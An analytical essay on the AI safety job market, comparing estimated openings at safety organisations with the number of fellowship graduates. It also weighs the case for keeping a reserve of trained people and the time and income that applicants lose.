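At those rates, the field adds 126 technical and 150 non-technical posts a year, or 276 altogether. Nobody has published a turnover rate, but if 10% of the 1,100 staff leave the field each year, that opens another 110 posts, for a total of 386 openings a year. This excludes people who move between safety organisations, because they fill one post while vacating another.

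*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. If every opening went to one of them, there would be jobs for 15 to 19% of them. In practice, some openings go to experienced people, whom many employers prefer.

The estimate is rough, and the growth rates are probably its weakest part. McAleese didn't have staff numbers for each year, so the model gives every organisation its 2025 headcount for every year since its founding. The 21% therefore includes growth from new organisations but not the growth of existing ones. McAleese's 2022 count was 400 people, and reaching 1,100 three years later means growth of 40% a year. That is likely to be too high, because the 2025 list also includes organisations that the earlier one missed. The 30% for non-technical staff is likely to overstate future growth. It comes from fitting a straight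 line, which adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage should fall as the field grows.

There doesn't seem to be a newer count. In May 2026, Żurek listed a reliable 2026 headcount among the things somebody should publish. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, covers only AI companies and estimates that their safety-focused staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. That would be a few hundred people, compared with the 85 technical safety staff that McAleese counted at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Adding 300 people to the technical headcount would mean about 93 more openings a year, which helps but doesn't change the conclusion.

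The next table shows how far more generous assumptions could go.

| Assumption | Openings a year | Share of 2,000–2,500 fellows |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's headcount and growth rates | 386 | 15–19% |
| Headcount 50% higher | 579 | 23–29% |
| Headcount twice as high | 772 | 31–39% |
| McAleese's headcount, growing 40% a year | 550 | 22–28% |
| Headcount twice as high, growing 40% a year | 1,100 | 44–55% |

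All the rows assume 10% turnover.

The shortage of jobs is much worse on the technical side. With 10% turnover, a technical workforce of 600 that grows 21% a year has 186 openings a year. If the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows all wanted technical posts, there would be one opening for every 11 to 13 of them. The non-technical workforce of 500 has about 200 openings, and Żurek guesses that the number of people finishing governance and policy fellowships each year is in the mid-hundreds. If that means 500, there are two openings for every five fellows. These categories are messy, since some research fellows study policy and technical organisations also hire operations staff. Still, if training is cut because there are too few jobs, the cut should fall mainly on technical research places. This fits Żurek's view that the field trains too few generalists compared with researchers.

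### Why 80% can't be the rate for every fellowship

For 80% of the people finishing research fellowships in 2026 to get jobs in the field, employers would have to hire 1,600 to 2,000 of them. That is four to five times the estimate of 386, and even the highest estimate in the table falls 500 short. Turnover would provide 110 openings, so the field would have to grow by 135 to 172% in a single year to create the rest.

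The total number of alumni is also hard to reconcile with the size of the field. If Clay's 647 profiles are a third to a half of all alumni, the nine fellowships have trained roughly 1,300 to 1,900 people. If 80% of them work in AI safety, that is 1,000 to 1,550 people, about as many as McAleese counts in the entire field, or more. Alumni should be only part of that count, because the field already had about 400 people in 2022, when MATS was a year old, and many people have joined since without doing a fellowship.

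One programme can still have a very high placement rate. MATS made about 120 offers for its summer 2026 cohort. If it ran three cohorts of that size a year and 80% of fellows found jobs, they would take 288 of the 386 openings, leaving about 100 for everybody else. MATS's success would then partly explain why other programmes' graduates struggle. Small programmes could also do well. Thomas-Walters's audit includes claimed placement rates of 90% for LASR Labs, which takes 12 to 16 people at a time, and 70% for Talos (58 of 83 alumni). However, LASR's figure appears only in recruitment posts and Talos's only in an appeal for donations.

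Żurek also doubts that the 80% figure applies to every programme, and expects lower rates from short or remote programmes and from those that admit people less committed to AI safety. On the lowest estimate of openings, halving the number of research fellows would leave openings for only 31 to 39% of those who remained. Cuts alone would have to remove more than 80% of places to match the number of fellows to the number of openings.

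### What could explain the gap

The field may have more jobs than McAleese counted. One commenter noticed that McAleese had raised the estimate of technical researchers in 2016 from fewer than 50 to more than 100, and inferred from such revisions that the current count was probably 50 to 100% too low. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because McAleese had also changed the method in a way that raises the numbers for early years. Company staffing is better evidence of an undercount. McAleese counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, who would have had trouble supervising its 200-plus fellows while doing their own research. McAleese also accepts that the count could miss many people who spend only some of their time on safety.

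If many jobs are uncounted, cutting intake could cause a staff shortage that the public figures wouldn't show. But there would have to be four or five times as many jobs as the number counted to employ 80% of fellows, and some of the counted jobs depend on training. MATS, Constellation and Apart account for 68 of the 604 technical staff, and a large cut to fellowships would eliminate some of those posts.

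Repeat fellows make the supply look bigger than it is. In Clay's data, 80 people had done a fellowship before and 72 had done one after, so the average person had done at least 1.23 fellowships. If the figure of 2,000 to 2,500 counts completed fellowships rather than people, it represents perhaps 1,600 to 2,000 people. Repeats can also inflate the placement rate if someone in a second fellowship counts as working in AI safety. A funder worried about this could limit repeat places instead of cutting the total, which would let in more newcomers but also put more people on the job market. Another commenter wondered how many people return mainly for the money. For those people, a small grant to cover a few months of job-hunting would do as well as a second fellowship, without taking a mentor's time.

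Many fellows aren't looking for a job yet. In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, 48% were studying for a degree. One respondent to the alumni survey had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis. If half of the 2026 fellows return to their studies, only 1,000 to 1,250 will be looking for work soon. Most of the rest will look later, when they will compete with newer graduates, so this mostly delays the problem. Programme dates cause a smaller delay. MATS scheduled its autumn 2026 cohort to finish on 4 December, too late for most of those fellows to start a job that year. Cutting places for students would do little for today's applicants and would reduce the number of candidates two or three years from now, when nobody knows how many jobs there will be.

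Independent researchers account for more of the gap than any of this. They were 29% of the respondents to the MATS survey, and they count as working in AI safety without filling a post at an organisation. The number the field can support depends on grants, so a funder could keep intake high by funding more independent researchers. Whether that would be a good use of money depends on why they work alone. Some may have a promising idea that no organisation will pursue, while others may have failed to get hired, and the survey puts both in the same category. Some would apparently rather have a job, since 39% of all respondents said that job recommendations would help them. To the extent that independent researchers are waiting for jobs, the 80% figure includes people who are part of the surplus that critics complain about.

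The remaining possibility is that many of the missing alumni have left the field. If 80% of the alumni in Clay's dataset work in AI safety but only 40% of the missing alumni do, the true rate for the nine fellowships is 53–60%. If none of the missing alumni do, the rate is 27–40%. That would be the best evidence for cutting intake, or at least for cutting the programmes whose graduates leave most often. Even then, the rate for these nine would be above 15–19%, so the other explanations must account for part of the difference, unless the many programmes outside the dataset do much worse.

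Several explanations together could close the gap, though no single one does. The low figure of 2,000 completed fellowships represents about 1,600 people after allowing for repeats. If 80% of those people work in AI safety, with 29% of the 1,600 working independently and another 20% doing safety research as students, that leaves about 500 with posts at organisations. A field 50% larger than McAleese's count would have 579 openings. That would be enough only if employers gave nearly nine in ten openings to recent fellows, which is hard to believe when so many employers want experience. Even in this favourable case, fewer than a third of the fellows have a post at an organisation. A modest cut in research places would then mostly reduce independent and student research, and few employers would notice.

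## Keeping a reserve of trained people for a sudden rise in demand

The estimate of 386 openings a year is based on the field's present size and rate of growth. If demand for AI safety staff tripled in 2027, programmes that had cut places in 2026 would have done so just before more graduates were needed. Some people who want to keep intake up therefore treat the surplus of graduates as a reserve. It looks wasteful until it is needed, but it may be too late to start training people once demand rises.

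Much of the supporting case comes from Bergal (March 2026) and starts from what field-builders call the multiplier effect. If a researcher takes some time away from their own research to get an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for the rest of the friend's career, the researcher nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution. Bergal says this depends on how good the researcher's own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent.

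Trying to persuade the friend can be worthwhile even if the odds of success are quite low. If the attempt takes a month and both people have 30 working years ahead of them, it's worth making if it has better than a 1 in 360 chance of success. If AI systems will take over the work in three years, the chance has to be better than 1 in 36, which is still modest. The argument is weaker on what happens after the friend agrees, because a friend who can't find a post, or who displaces a candidate nearly as good, adds little.

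80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning to BlueDot, which has a staff of seven. Nearly 1,000 people its courses have reached now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is only an illustration, but even 1% would give about 10 careers. The figure of 1,000 is harder to accept, because McAleese counted only about 1,100 people in the whole field in 2025. Either nine in ten of them had taken a BlueDot course or, more plausibly, BlueDot counts a much wider range of jobs.

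80,000 Hours also responds to the worry that graduates merely displace each other. It argues that the best people in a field produce far more than their peers, and that the best candidate for an AI safety job is often much better than the second best. If so, training 50 more people could be worthwhile if one or two turn out to be exceptional, even if the rest never get a job in the field.

The clearest argument for a reserve is in a comment on Bergal's post. The commenter expected much more money for AI safety soon, from Anthropic's staff and from wider public alarm about AI, and argued that the field would then run short of good people and projects to fund. Training programmes produce both, but they take time to set up, and some, like MATS, build on their own earlier results.

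Another reason to invest in people is that nobody knows which research directions or policies will matter in three years. Someone who understands the subject can switch between them, while a grant for a particular project is tied to that project.

Julian Hazell, who makes AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that they would move "a decent number of people" from research and policy into capacity-building if they had a magic wand. Hazell's career began with a grant from the same funder and a GovAI fellowship.

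### What the Coefficient Giving surveys found

Bergal's main evidence that this work succeeds is the 2023 survey of 329 people, in which a quarter named a university group, and a similar survey from 2020. When respondents in 2023 listed their top four influences, 60% included, without prompting, at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. After university groups, the most common of these were 80,000 Hours (20%) and the effective altruism movement's conferences (12%).

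Bergal acknowledges that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity-building. She also acknowledges that respondents knew who was asking, which may have brought Coefficient Giving's grantees to mind. Even if a third of the respondents came through such organisations and all of them named a grantee, about 40% of the rest would still have named one. So the result could still be useful even if the bias is large.

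The result may not mean that people would have done something else without the influences they named. Hazell thinks they would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but that the grant and the fellowship got them there much faster. Catherine Brewer, a colleague of Hazell's, guesses that knowing people in Oxford who took AI safety seriously sped things up by about six months. A six-month gain is worth very little if the person then spends six months waiting for a job.

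The survey also provides little evidence about fellowships. MATS received 6 mentions, bootcamps run by Redwood 7 and an online introductory course 5, a total of 18, compared with 82 for university groups and 37 for the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of AI safety. This is partly because the survey mostly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had barely started, and Bergal warns against treating it as up to date. But as evidence for keeping intake up, the survey supports reading groups, career advice and conferences much more strongly than another hundred paid research places.

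Most of the stories Bergal collected from individuals fit this pattern. Neel Nanda, who now works on safety at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance until a call with 80,000 Hours and some introductions to people in the field made a year of internships seem worth trying. Max Nadeau met someone at a retreat who offered a job as a teaching assistant on a Redwood bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. Nadeau planned to stay for three days but stayed for six weeks, and an internship followed. These stories are hand-picked, but they show that a little contact can be enough, and how much it helped in those years to have an employer nearby with room for one more person.

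### The expected money from Anthropic

Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, argued that many Anthropic employees were sympathetic to effective altruism and might soon have billions of dollars to give away, so donors with similar views should give sooner, while money was still scarce. At the time, people were discussing a valuation of $300 billion, and a prediction market gave a median date of June 2027 for Anthropic's stock market debut. The company went public in November 2026 at about $1.5 trillion.

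Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three possible sources of charitable funding from Anthropic shares. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund, but has announced no timetable for giving the money away. Employees have pledged shares, which the company matches at up to three for one, and the pledges and matches come to about $70 billion at the same share price. The seven cofounders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offering price, but the company's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

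Very little of this money is available yet. Most employees can't sell their shares for up to 180 days, and the cofounders can't for up to a year, though some shares may be released earlier. Many employees will put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money on to a charity. But the gifts are already a cost in Anthropic's accounts, as Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

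It's also unclear how much of the money will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes groups working on extreme poverty and wild animal welfare that are preparing for the same donors. Anthropic's corporate giving so far includes $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, starting with a food bank, and $200 million for work on AI's effects on the labour market. Employees may choose differently, and Kaufman's description of them suggests many will.

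Even a small share of this money would be a lot for a field of this size. Suppose 5% of the $70 billion from employees and matching goes to AI safety over ten years, and one post costs $250,000 a year including overheads. That would pay for 1,400 posts, more than McAleese counted in the entire field. A 1% share would pay for 280.

New funding may not create jobs quickly, though. Coefficient Giving's total funding for technical safety research, security and field-building doubled between 2024 and 2025, while McAleese estimated that staff numbers were growing by only 21 to 30% a year. These figures cover different organisations, and hiring comes some time after a grant. But they suggest that a large rise in donations in 2027 would create jobs over several years, which would give programmes more time to respond than "surge" implies.

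### Skills that lapse, and research that AI may take over

A reserve is useful only if its members are still willing and able to do the work when they are needed. Some critics of expansion expect trainees who don't find jobs to lose most of what they learned or leave the field, which would waste the training. Nobody has measured how fast this happens. Knowledge of particular models and software probably goes out of date within a year or two, but an understanding of the main arguments and professional contacts should last longer.

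Some people will be more useful to AI safety after a few years elsewhere. Someone who leaves a fellowship, manages a software team for three years and comes back has the experience that employers say they can't find. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety has many people early in their careers and few experienced managers. A future manager or head of operations could be better off waiting in an ordinary job than in a second fellowship. For a researcher, an ordinary job is probably worse, though work close to the subject would help.

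The people still available when demand surges are also likely to be weaker on average than the group that finished training, because the best graduates get other offers first. This matters a great deal if 80,000 Hours is right that a few exceptional people account for much of the value.

A newer objection comes from a commenter on Bergal's post, who guessed that about half of the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, because the systems will improve faster than these people do. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, and so would start giving less priority now to the earliest stages of training, which come out best in Bergal's survey.

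Another commenter replied that people in AI safety do very little of their good through research. They thought most of it comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and what they could do about it, and some from building tools that help governments or companies coordinate. They added that capacity-building attracts very able people who already use AI models to learn faster, and that nobody needs five years of research experience to be useful.

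The first commenter partly agreed, saying that the objection applied much less to policy and communications. But they pointed out that someone who can't contribute to research will find it harder to get a mentor or collaborators, who would gain little from the arrangement. That is a bigger difficulty for a researcher than for someone who wants to brief legislators or write for a newspaper. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Policy work has few checkable answers, which is some reason to expect people to remain useful in it for longer.

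Research is the more exposed line of work, and research fellows far outnumber all the others in the present reserve. Garg finds that mechanistic interpretability ranks first among the subjects programmes offer them. If the half who fall behind are mostly researchers, a funder who wants a reserve should want a different kind from the one the field is building.

Anthropic has given some support to both sides. In November 2026 it opened a paid residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers from other fields, saying that framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing matter more and more in AI research. Newcomers straight from university rarely have that kind of judgement. But in the same announcement, Anthropic said its existing fellowship had shown how quickly new researchers can contribute, and named three pieces of work by past fellows, including Petri, a tool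 for auditing AI models.

The residency also suggests that the field can treat physicists, mathematicians and engineers as a reserve. There are already many of them, and other employers pay for their training, so the reserve costs the field nothing to maintain. Anthropic doesn't require a background in machine learning, and it expects placements of six weeks to six months to prepare residents for full-time AI research. It is also offering the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, which few nonprofits could match.

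### Short timelines as a reason to train, and a reason not to

Forecasts of AI progress published in November 2026 differ by more than a decade. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

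Bergal thinks short timelines count somewhat against work with high-school students, but not against most other capacity-building. In Bergal's experience, people, including some university students, often do useful work less than a year after getting involved. So someone who started an introductory course in January 2027 might be useful by January 2028. That would leave about a year for research if Patel's forecast is right, and twelve years if Erdil's median is. At $40,000 per trainee, each useful year would cost $40,000 in the first case and about $3,300 in the second, and either is reasonable if the trainee has a post waiting.

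If a newcomer can become useful within a year, the case for training a reserve in advance is weaker, because the field can wait for the surge in demand, train people then, and lose only that year. How much the year matters depends on when AI takes over the work. If the surge comes in January 2029 and AI takes over the work in January 2032, people trained in advance have three years of work ahead of them and people trained afterwards have two, so the reserve provides 50% more. If AI takes over the work in January 2040 instead, they have eleven years and ten, and the reserve provides only 10% more. If AI takes over the work before the surge, nobody uses the reserve, so short timelines alone don't make a reserve valuable. It is most valuable if the surge comes soon and people stay useful for a few years after it.

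The commenter who expected newcomers to fall behind also made a point that favours training now. They thought that a person's job may soon consist of managing AI agents, and that an AI agent could do even that job better than someone without a minimum understanding of AI safety. If so, people who acquire that understanding in 2027 might stay useful, but those who start in 2029 might never become useful, so training people after the surge would not replace training them before it. This is speculative, and it conflicts with the commenter's wish to cut the earliest stages, unless enough people are already in the pipeline.

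### What readiness would have to be worth

Whether a reserve is worth its cost depends heavily on the odds that it will be used, as a rough calculation with assumed inputs shows. Suppose training costs $40,000 per person, close to the $39,000 that MATS spends on one fellow's stipend and computing. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance of a surge, and that if one comes, a given trainee has a 25% chance of still being available and suitable. The field then has a 7.5% chance of using any one trainee, so on average it has to train about 13 people for each one it uses. To justify the cost of training, having that one person ready must be worth about $533,000.

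| Assumption changed | Cost per trainee | Chance of a surge | Chance trainee is available and suitable | What readiness must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | 30% | 25% | $533,000 |
| Surge twice as likely | $40,000 | 60% | 25% | $267,000 |
| Surge a third as likely | $40,000 | 10% | 25% | $1,600,000 |
| AI overtakes half of the trainees | $40,000 | 30% | 12.5% | $1,067,000 |
| Research done in training repays half the cost | $20,000 | 30% | 25% | $267,000 |
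| $10,000 of later support keeps twice as many available | $50,000 | 30% | 50% | $333,000 |
| Surge twice as likely, and twice as many available | $40,000 | 60% | 50% | $133,000 |

If the field can train a replacement in a year for another $40,000, readiness saves that money and a year's delay. These sums should be compared with that saving, not with the value of a whole career. On the starting assumptions, the year saved must be worth $493,000 for the reserve to break even, which is near the top of what Anthropic offers established technical leaders for a year's work. That is a lot to expect of a recent trainee, though not absurd if the year is critical. On the most favourable assumptions in the table, the year need only be worth $93,000, so a reserve is easy to justify.

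The calculation also leaves out the time of mentors and trainees, which would raise the cost. It leaves out anything useful that people do while they wait, such as good independent research, which would lower the net cost.

Spending money on people already trained looks better than training more. Armies register their reservists, pay them and call them back for exercises, while AI safety programmes mostly have only alumni lists. If spending $10,000 per person on refresher courses, small grants or a week with a research team doubled the share who remain available, the necessary value would fall from $533,000 to $333,000. Nobody knows whether such support would have that effect, but a programme could find out fairly cheaply by offering it to half of one cohort.

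A funder could also keep the ability to train people quickly, rather than a reserve of trained people. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes putting together a two-week programme in San Francisco for people who want to found AI safety organisations. Two days after the organisers began advertising it, they had five sign-ups, three of them spam. Five days later, they had 30 participants and were turning good candidates away.

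This suggests that courses and venues needn't exist years in advance. It's much weaker evidence that the field can produce people at short notice. Participants who were ready to found an organisation that week must have learned about the subject elsewhere, so if anything, the organisers were drawing on the reserve of trained people. A research fellowship also needs months of a mentor's attention, which two weeks of workshops don't.

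### Did demand rise in 2026?

The autumn of 2026 should have been a good time to see whether public alarm creates jobs. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported a surge in public attention to AI risk.

The only hiring figure comes from LinkedIn. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a report on a Ukrainian technology news site, says that LinkedIn's chief executive put the growth in AI safety vacancies at 91% in twelve months. The report appeared on 1 October, so most of that period came before the September surge, which can explain very little of the rise.

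LinkedIn's category is also much broader than the field that fellowships train people for. The jobs InternetUA lists include a strategist on child and family safety at Google, a compliance manager at Meta, and an analyst at Anthropic who enforces safety rules, partly on child protection. Some graduates could do this work, but few trained for it. Even if openings in the narrower field had also grown by 91%, from 386 to about 737 a year, they would have been enough for only 29 to 37% of the people finishing research fellowships. There seems to be no public count of hiring by AI safety organisations since September. Organisations usually need months to raise money and run a hiring round, so the absence of visible growth by early December is weak evidence that none is coming.

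New laws are a more predictable source of jobs. Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. If the law covers five companies and each audit needs 20 people, it would create 100 jobs, some of which would go to experienced auditors. Because the law sets the date in advance, programmes can train people for these jobs in 2027 and don't need a standing reserve.

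Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay that calls for outside testing and for evaluators inside the labs. Another 20 people at each of five companies would add 100 posts. But this is only a proposal, and Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called it "regulatory capture". A reserve of people who knew how to test models would be useful if such a law passed with little warning. But on these assumptions the two measures together would create about 200 posts, roughly half a year's openings on the low estimate. That alone could not justify training 2,000 research fellows a year.

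Only the expected donations could create enough demand to employ most of the surplus, and they depend on the price of AI shares, which fell for much of the autumn. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index dropped 5.5% on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, and an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. According to Canelakes, the estimated value of Anthropic's fund, its employees' pledges and the matching gifts fell from $156 billion to $144 billion within four days of the company's first day of trading.

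If Anthropic's shares lost half their value, 5% of the employees' pledges and matches would still pay for about 700 posts over ten years, so a fall of that size would hardly matter. A deeper crash would harm the reserve by more than the loss of donations, because AI companies also employ many safety researchers and might dismiss some of them at the same time. Trainees would then be competing with experienced people for fewer jobs. But a crash could also slow AI development, which would give the field more time and reduce its need for a reserve.

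Programmes don't have to set the size of their intake years ahead. Many Anthropic employees will first be able to sell or donate most of their shares in spring 2027, and their early gifts should give some idea of how much is going to AI safety. MATS now admits three cohorts a year, so waiting until then to expand would mean about one fewer expanded cohort. A cut that loses mentors and experienced staff is harder to undo, so programmes have reason to keep those people while they wait to see whether the money arrives.

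## The costs borne by applicants and trainees who find no job

When programmes attract more people than employers can hire, applicants and graduates bear part of the burden in lost time, income and career progress. In a post in favour of funding more fellowships, the grantmaker Julian Hazell mentioned that colleagues had a Slack emoji for celebrating jumps in applications, and urged people who were struggling to get in to keep applying. A reader asked whether applying was also a good use of 5,000 applicants' time, and whether programmes could set a clear bar for having a realistic chance of admission.

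The question matters for policy because the people who decide how large the pool should be don't bear most of the burden. A larger pool gives a programme more people to choose from, and Pivotal (2026) offers $1,000 to anyone who recommends a successful applicant. Reading an application takes much less time than writing one. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an interview study of career changers and employers, gives a range of 30 seconds to about five minutes per candidate. Someone who spent four hours on the application has spent at least 48 times as long on it as the reviewer.

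Clay calls the people turned away "bycatch", the fish that a trawler catches by accident and throws back. People in effective altruism, the movement from which much of the field grew, already used the word. *Don't be bycatch* advised people whose job applications and projects had failed to start small and aim for slow progress. A commenter replied that it would be better to fix the problem at the level of the fisherman. The comparison is a little unfair to programmes, which can't tell whom they want until people apply. Some wasted effort is unavoidable, but programmes have a lot of control over how much there is.

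### How many hours a place costs

Suppose 5,000 people apply for 100 places and each spends 10 hours applying. Together they spend 50,000 hours, or 500 per place, slightly more than a fellow works in a full-time twelve-week programme. The 5,000 comes from the reader's question, while the 100 places and the 10 hours are assumptions.

In 2025, yeedrag logged how long each of seven applications took, and Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* estimates how long the fellowship's application takes.

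| Programme | Hours per applicant | Share who get a place | Applicant hours per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 10 | 2% | 500 |
| MATS (forms only) | 17 | 4.3–8% | 213–395 |
| ERA (all stages) | 2.1 | 1% | 213 |
| Pivotal (forms only) | 2–4 | 3.5% | 57–114 |
| SPAR (forms only) | 8 | 18% | 44 |

The MATS, ERA and SPAR hours come from one person, yeedrag, who may have been unusually thorough. Even so, ERA's figure shows how much the design of an application matters. yeedrag believes that ERA makes offers to only about 1% of applicants, but its first form took two hours and only about a fifth of applicants went on to a half-hour recorded interview. MATS has an acceptance rate several times higher but may still take more applicant time per place, because yeedrag spent 13 hours on questions from particular mentors before any applicants had been ruled out.

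*New talent is coming to AI safety* estimates that if 500 candidates each spend four hours applying for one post, they spend 2,000 hours in total. Even if 90% of the applications are AI-generated and took almost no effort, the other 50 still took 200 hours.

The total is bearable for someone who does well, though. yeedrag spent about 61 hours applying to all seven programmes, or a week and a half of full-time work, and received three offers. The burden is heavier for people who keep trying for months.

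### Two accounts of trying to get in

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* is by someone who began moving full-time into AI safety in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. The writer came to think this was practice at looking competent rather than at being useful. They now advise people to choose a risk they want to reduce, find out who is already working on it, and offer those people specific help for free. The advice is for readers who expect powerful AI soon, have struggled to find a position, can motivate themselves, and have enough of a financial safety net.

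The last condition excludes a lot of people. One commenter recommended having at least six months more savings than you plan to use, and preferably a year. Another had seen people pressured to prove their commitment by leaving jobs or degrees, when this would have put their families in financial trouble. The writer had support from the EA Hotel, which provides free or cheap food and lodging to people working on causes such as AI safety.

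*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes one attempt to enter the field through unpaid work. Marais, a freelance web designer, became worried about AI in late 2025 and volunteered for two AI safety organisations, redesigning an events page for one and rebuilding the other's whole website. Career advisers and people at a conference said the field needed these skills. After six months of treating paid work as a side project, Marais had some promising leads but no paid work in AI safety. Marais had also heard "whispers of exploitation" from newcomers, who feel they must work for free to get paid work and should be willing to make sacrifices for the cause.

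People who stop applying may still sacrifice a lot. They replace hours of filling in forms, which mostly help nobody, with unpaid work that helps an organisation and might lead to a job. A commenter on Marais's post, who works in communications, argued more bluntly that if demand for generalists were really that high, nobody would need months of unpaid work to get hired.

Accounts like these are good evidence of how the costs arise. They can't show whether the writers would have been good at the job, or how common such experiences are, since people who give up quietly rarely write about it. Neither writer mentions finishing a fellowship, so their accounts don't represent the unemployed graduates whom critics of fast growth have in mind.

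Larger studies have some of the same problems. *New talent is coming to AI safety* is based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals, most of whom reported hundreds of hours of effort. One went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, and seven felt that carrying on was no longer sustainable. But most of the 18 came forward after an earlier article on the same subject. In *Thank You For Your Time*, a 2023 survey of people seeking jobs across effective altruism, 75 of the 84 respondents who described their feelings about the search reported negative ones. The survey recruited people who were still looking, and it had no comparison group of job-seekers elsewhere, who probably feel unhappy about searching too.

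People who finish a fellowship may lose the most money in the months afterwards. Pivotal's guide gives the example of a professional who would earn £16,000 in their current job during the nine-week fellowship but would receive £7,500 in stipend and benefits as a fellow, a loss of £8,500. If they then spend six months looking for an AI safety job without any income, they lose about another £46,000.

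### Do applicants know what they are choosing?

Nobody has to apply, but Pivotal argues that people usually should. Its calculator multiplies an applicant's chance of success by how much more the fellowship is worth to them than what they would otherwise earn. It then adds £10 for what they learn from applying and subtracts the cost of their time. In one example, an undergraduate has a 2% chance at a fellowship worth £12,500 more to them than the alternative. That chance is worth £250, the learning adds £10, and four hours of work cost £80, so applying is worth £180. By the same calculation, this student should apply if their chance is better than about 1 in 180.

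An applicant who had complained about the low odds replied that the average rate is misleading, because a few people probably have a very good chance while most have almost none. Suppose that 100 people like the undergraduate compete for 3.5 places, and that the ten strongest take 90% of them. Each of those ten has a 32% chance. The other 90 each have a 0.4% chance and lose about £21 on average by applying. Applying would look worthwhile to anyone in this larger group who relied on the published rate and didn't know their own chance was lower.

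Pivotal also notes that each application slightly lowers everyone else's chances. With a fixed number of places, most of the undergraduate's £250 is a loss to whoever would otherwise have had the place, and the field benefits only if the undergraduate is the better candidate. Applicants as a group still gain, because 29 applicants who each spend £80 worth of time use up about £2,300 per place, much less than the £12,500 the place is worth to the winner.

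The appeal to free choice is therefore fairly convincing for a short application, but less so for someone who gives up a year's income because people with a stake in recruitment said the field needed them. A commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* said that, typically, a university group tells students that hardly anyone works on AI safety, the students try to help, and programmes keep rejecting them. The commenter wanted recruiters to be honest about job prospects.

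Whether the time is wasted also depends on what people do with it. Marais gained two projects for a portfolio, while seven months of filling in application forms leaves little to show a future employer. A software engineer can usually return to industry, but a commenter on *The case for EA Endeavour Career Insurance* pointed out that someone who has spent the same period organising a community has fewer skills that other employers want. *A Plea to the Laid-off, from an ex-Googler* suggests adding a few AI safety applications to an ordinary job search, which takes less time.

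If programmes cut places from 100 to 50 and 5,000 people still applied, the total time applicants spend per available place would double to 1,000 hours. However, some of the 50 people who lost a place would avoid months of unsuccessful job-hunting. The total hours spent on applications would fall only if fewer people applied or each application got shorter, and programmes can bring about both without cutting places.

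### Honest odds and honest rejections

Pivotal already publishes its acceptance rate. In 2026 it also shortened its main application form, partly because its calculator had shown how much applicants' time mattered. The form now takes most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes per mentor.

People can't tell from average rates whether they themselves are likely to succeed. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, by a MATS fellow whom several other programmes had rejected, asks fellowships to publish the backgrounds of people they have accepted. Pivotal points applicants to its past cohorts, but adds that successful fellows have ranged from first-semester undergraduates to software engineers with decades of experience, a range so wide that almost anyone could still hope to get in.

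A minimum bar would be more useful if programmes could define one. yeedrag knows of people who got into MATS with 480 or 500 points out of 600 on its coding test, and says that most people with full marks don't get in. A minimum score there would therefore exclude some future fellows while sparing few others an unsuccessful application. A hiring manager who commented on Marais's post described a similar difficulty with jobs, saying that telling people to apply if they can do a certain task often tests their confidence, while requiring them to have done it before excludes capable newcomers.

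Programmes know more about people who have already applied. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests telling rejected applicants if they met the standard but there wasn't room for them. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, which compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, found a few doing something similar. Lateral Workshop, a programme for mid-career professionals, sends its best rejected applicants a separate email. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps, has seven versions of its rejection letter. Horizon, which works on policy careers, invites its strongest rejected applicants to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington.

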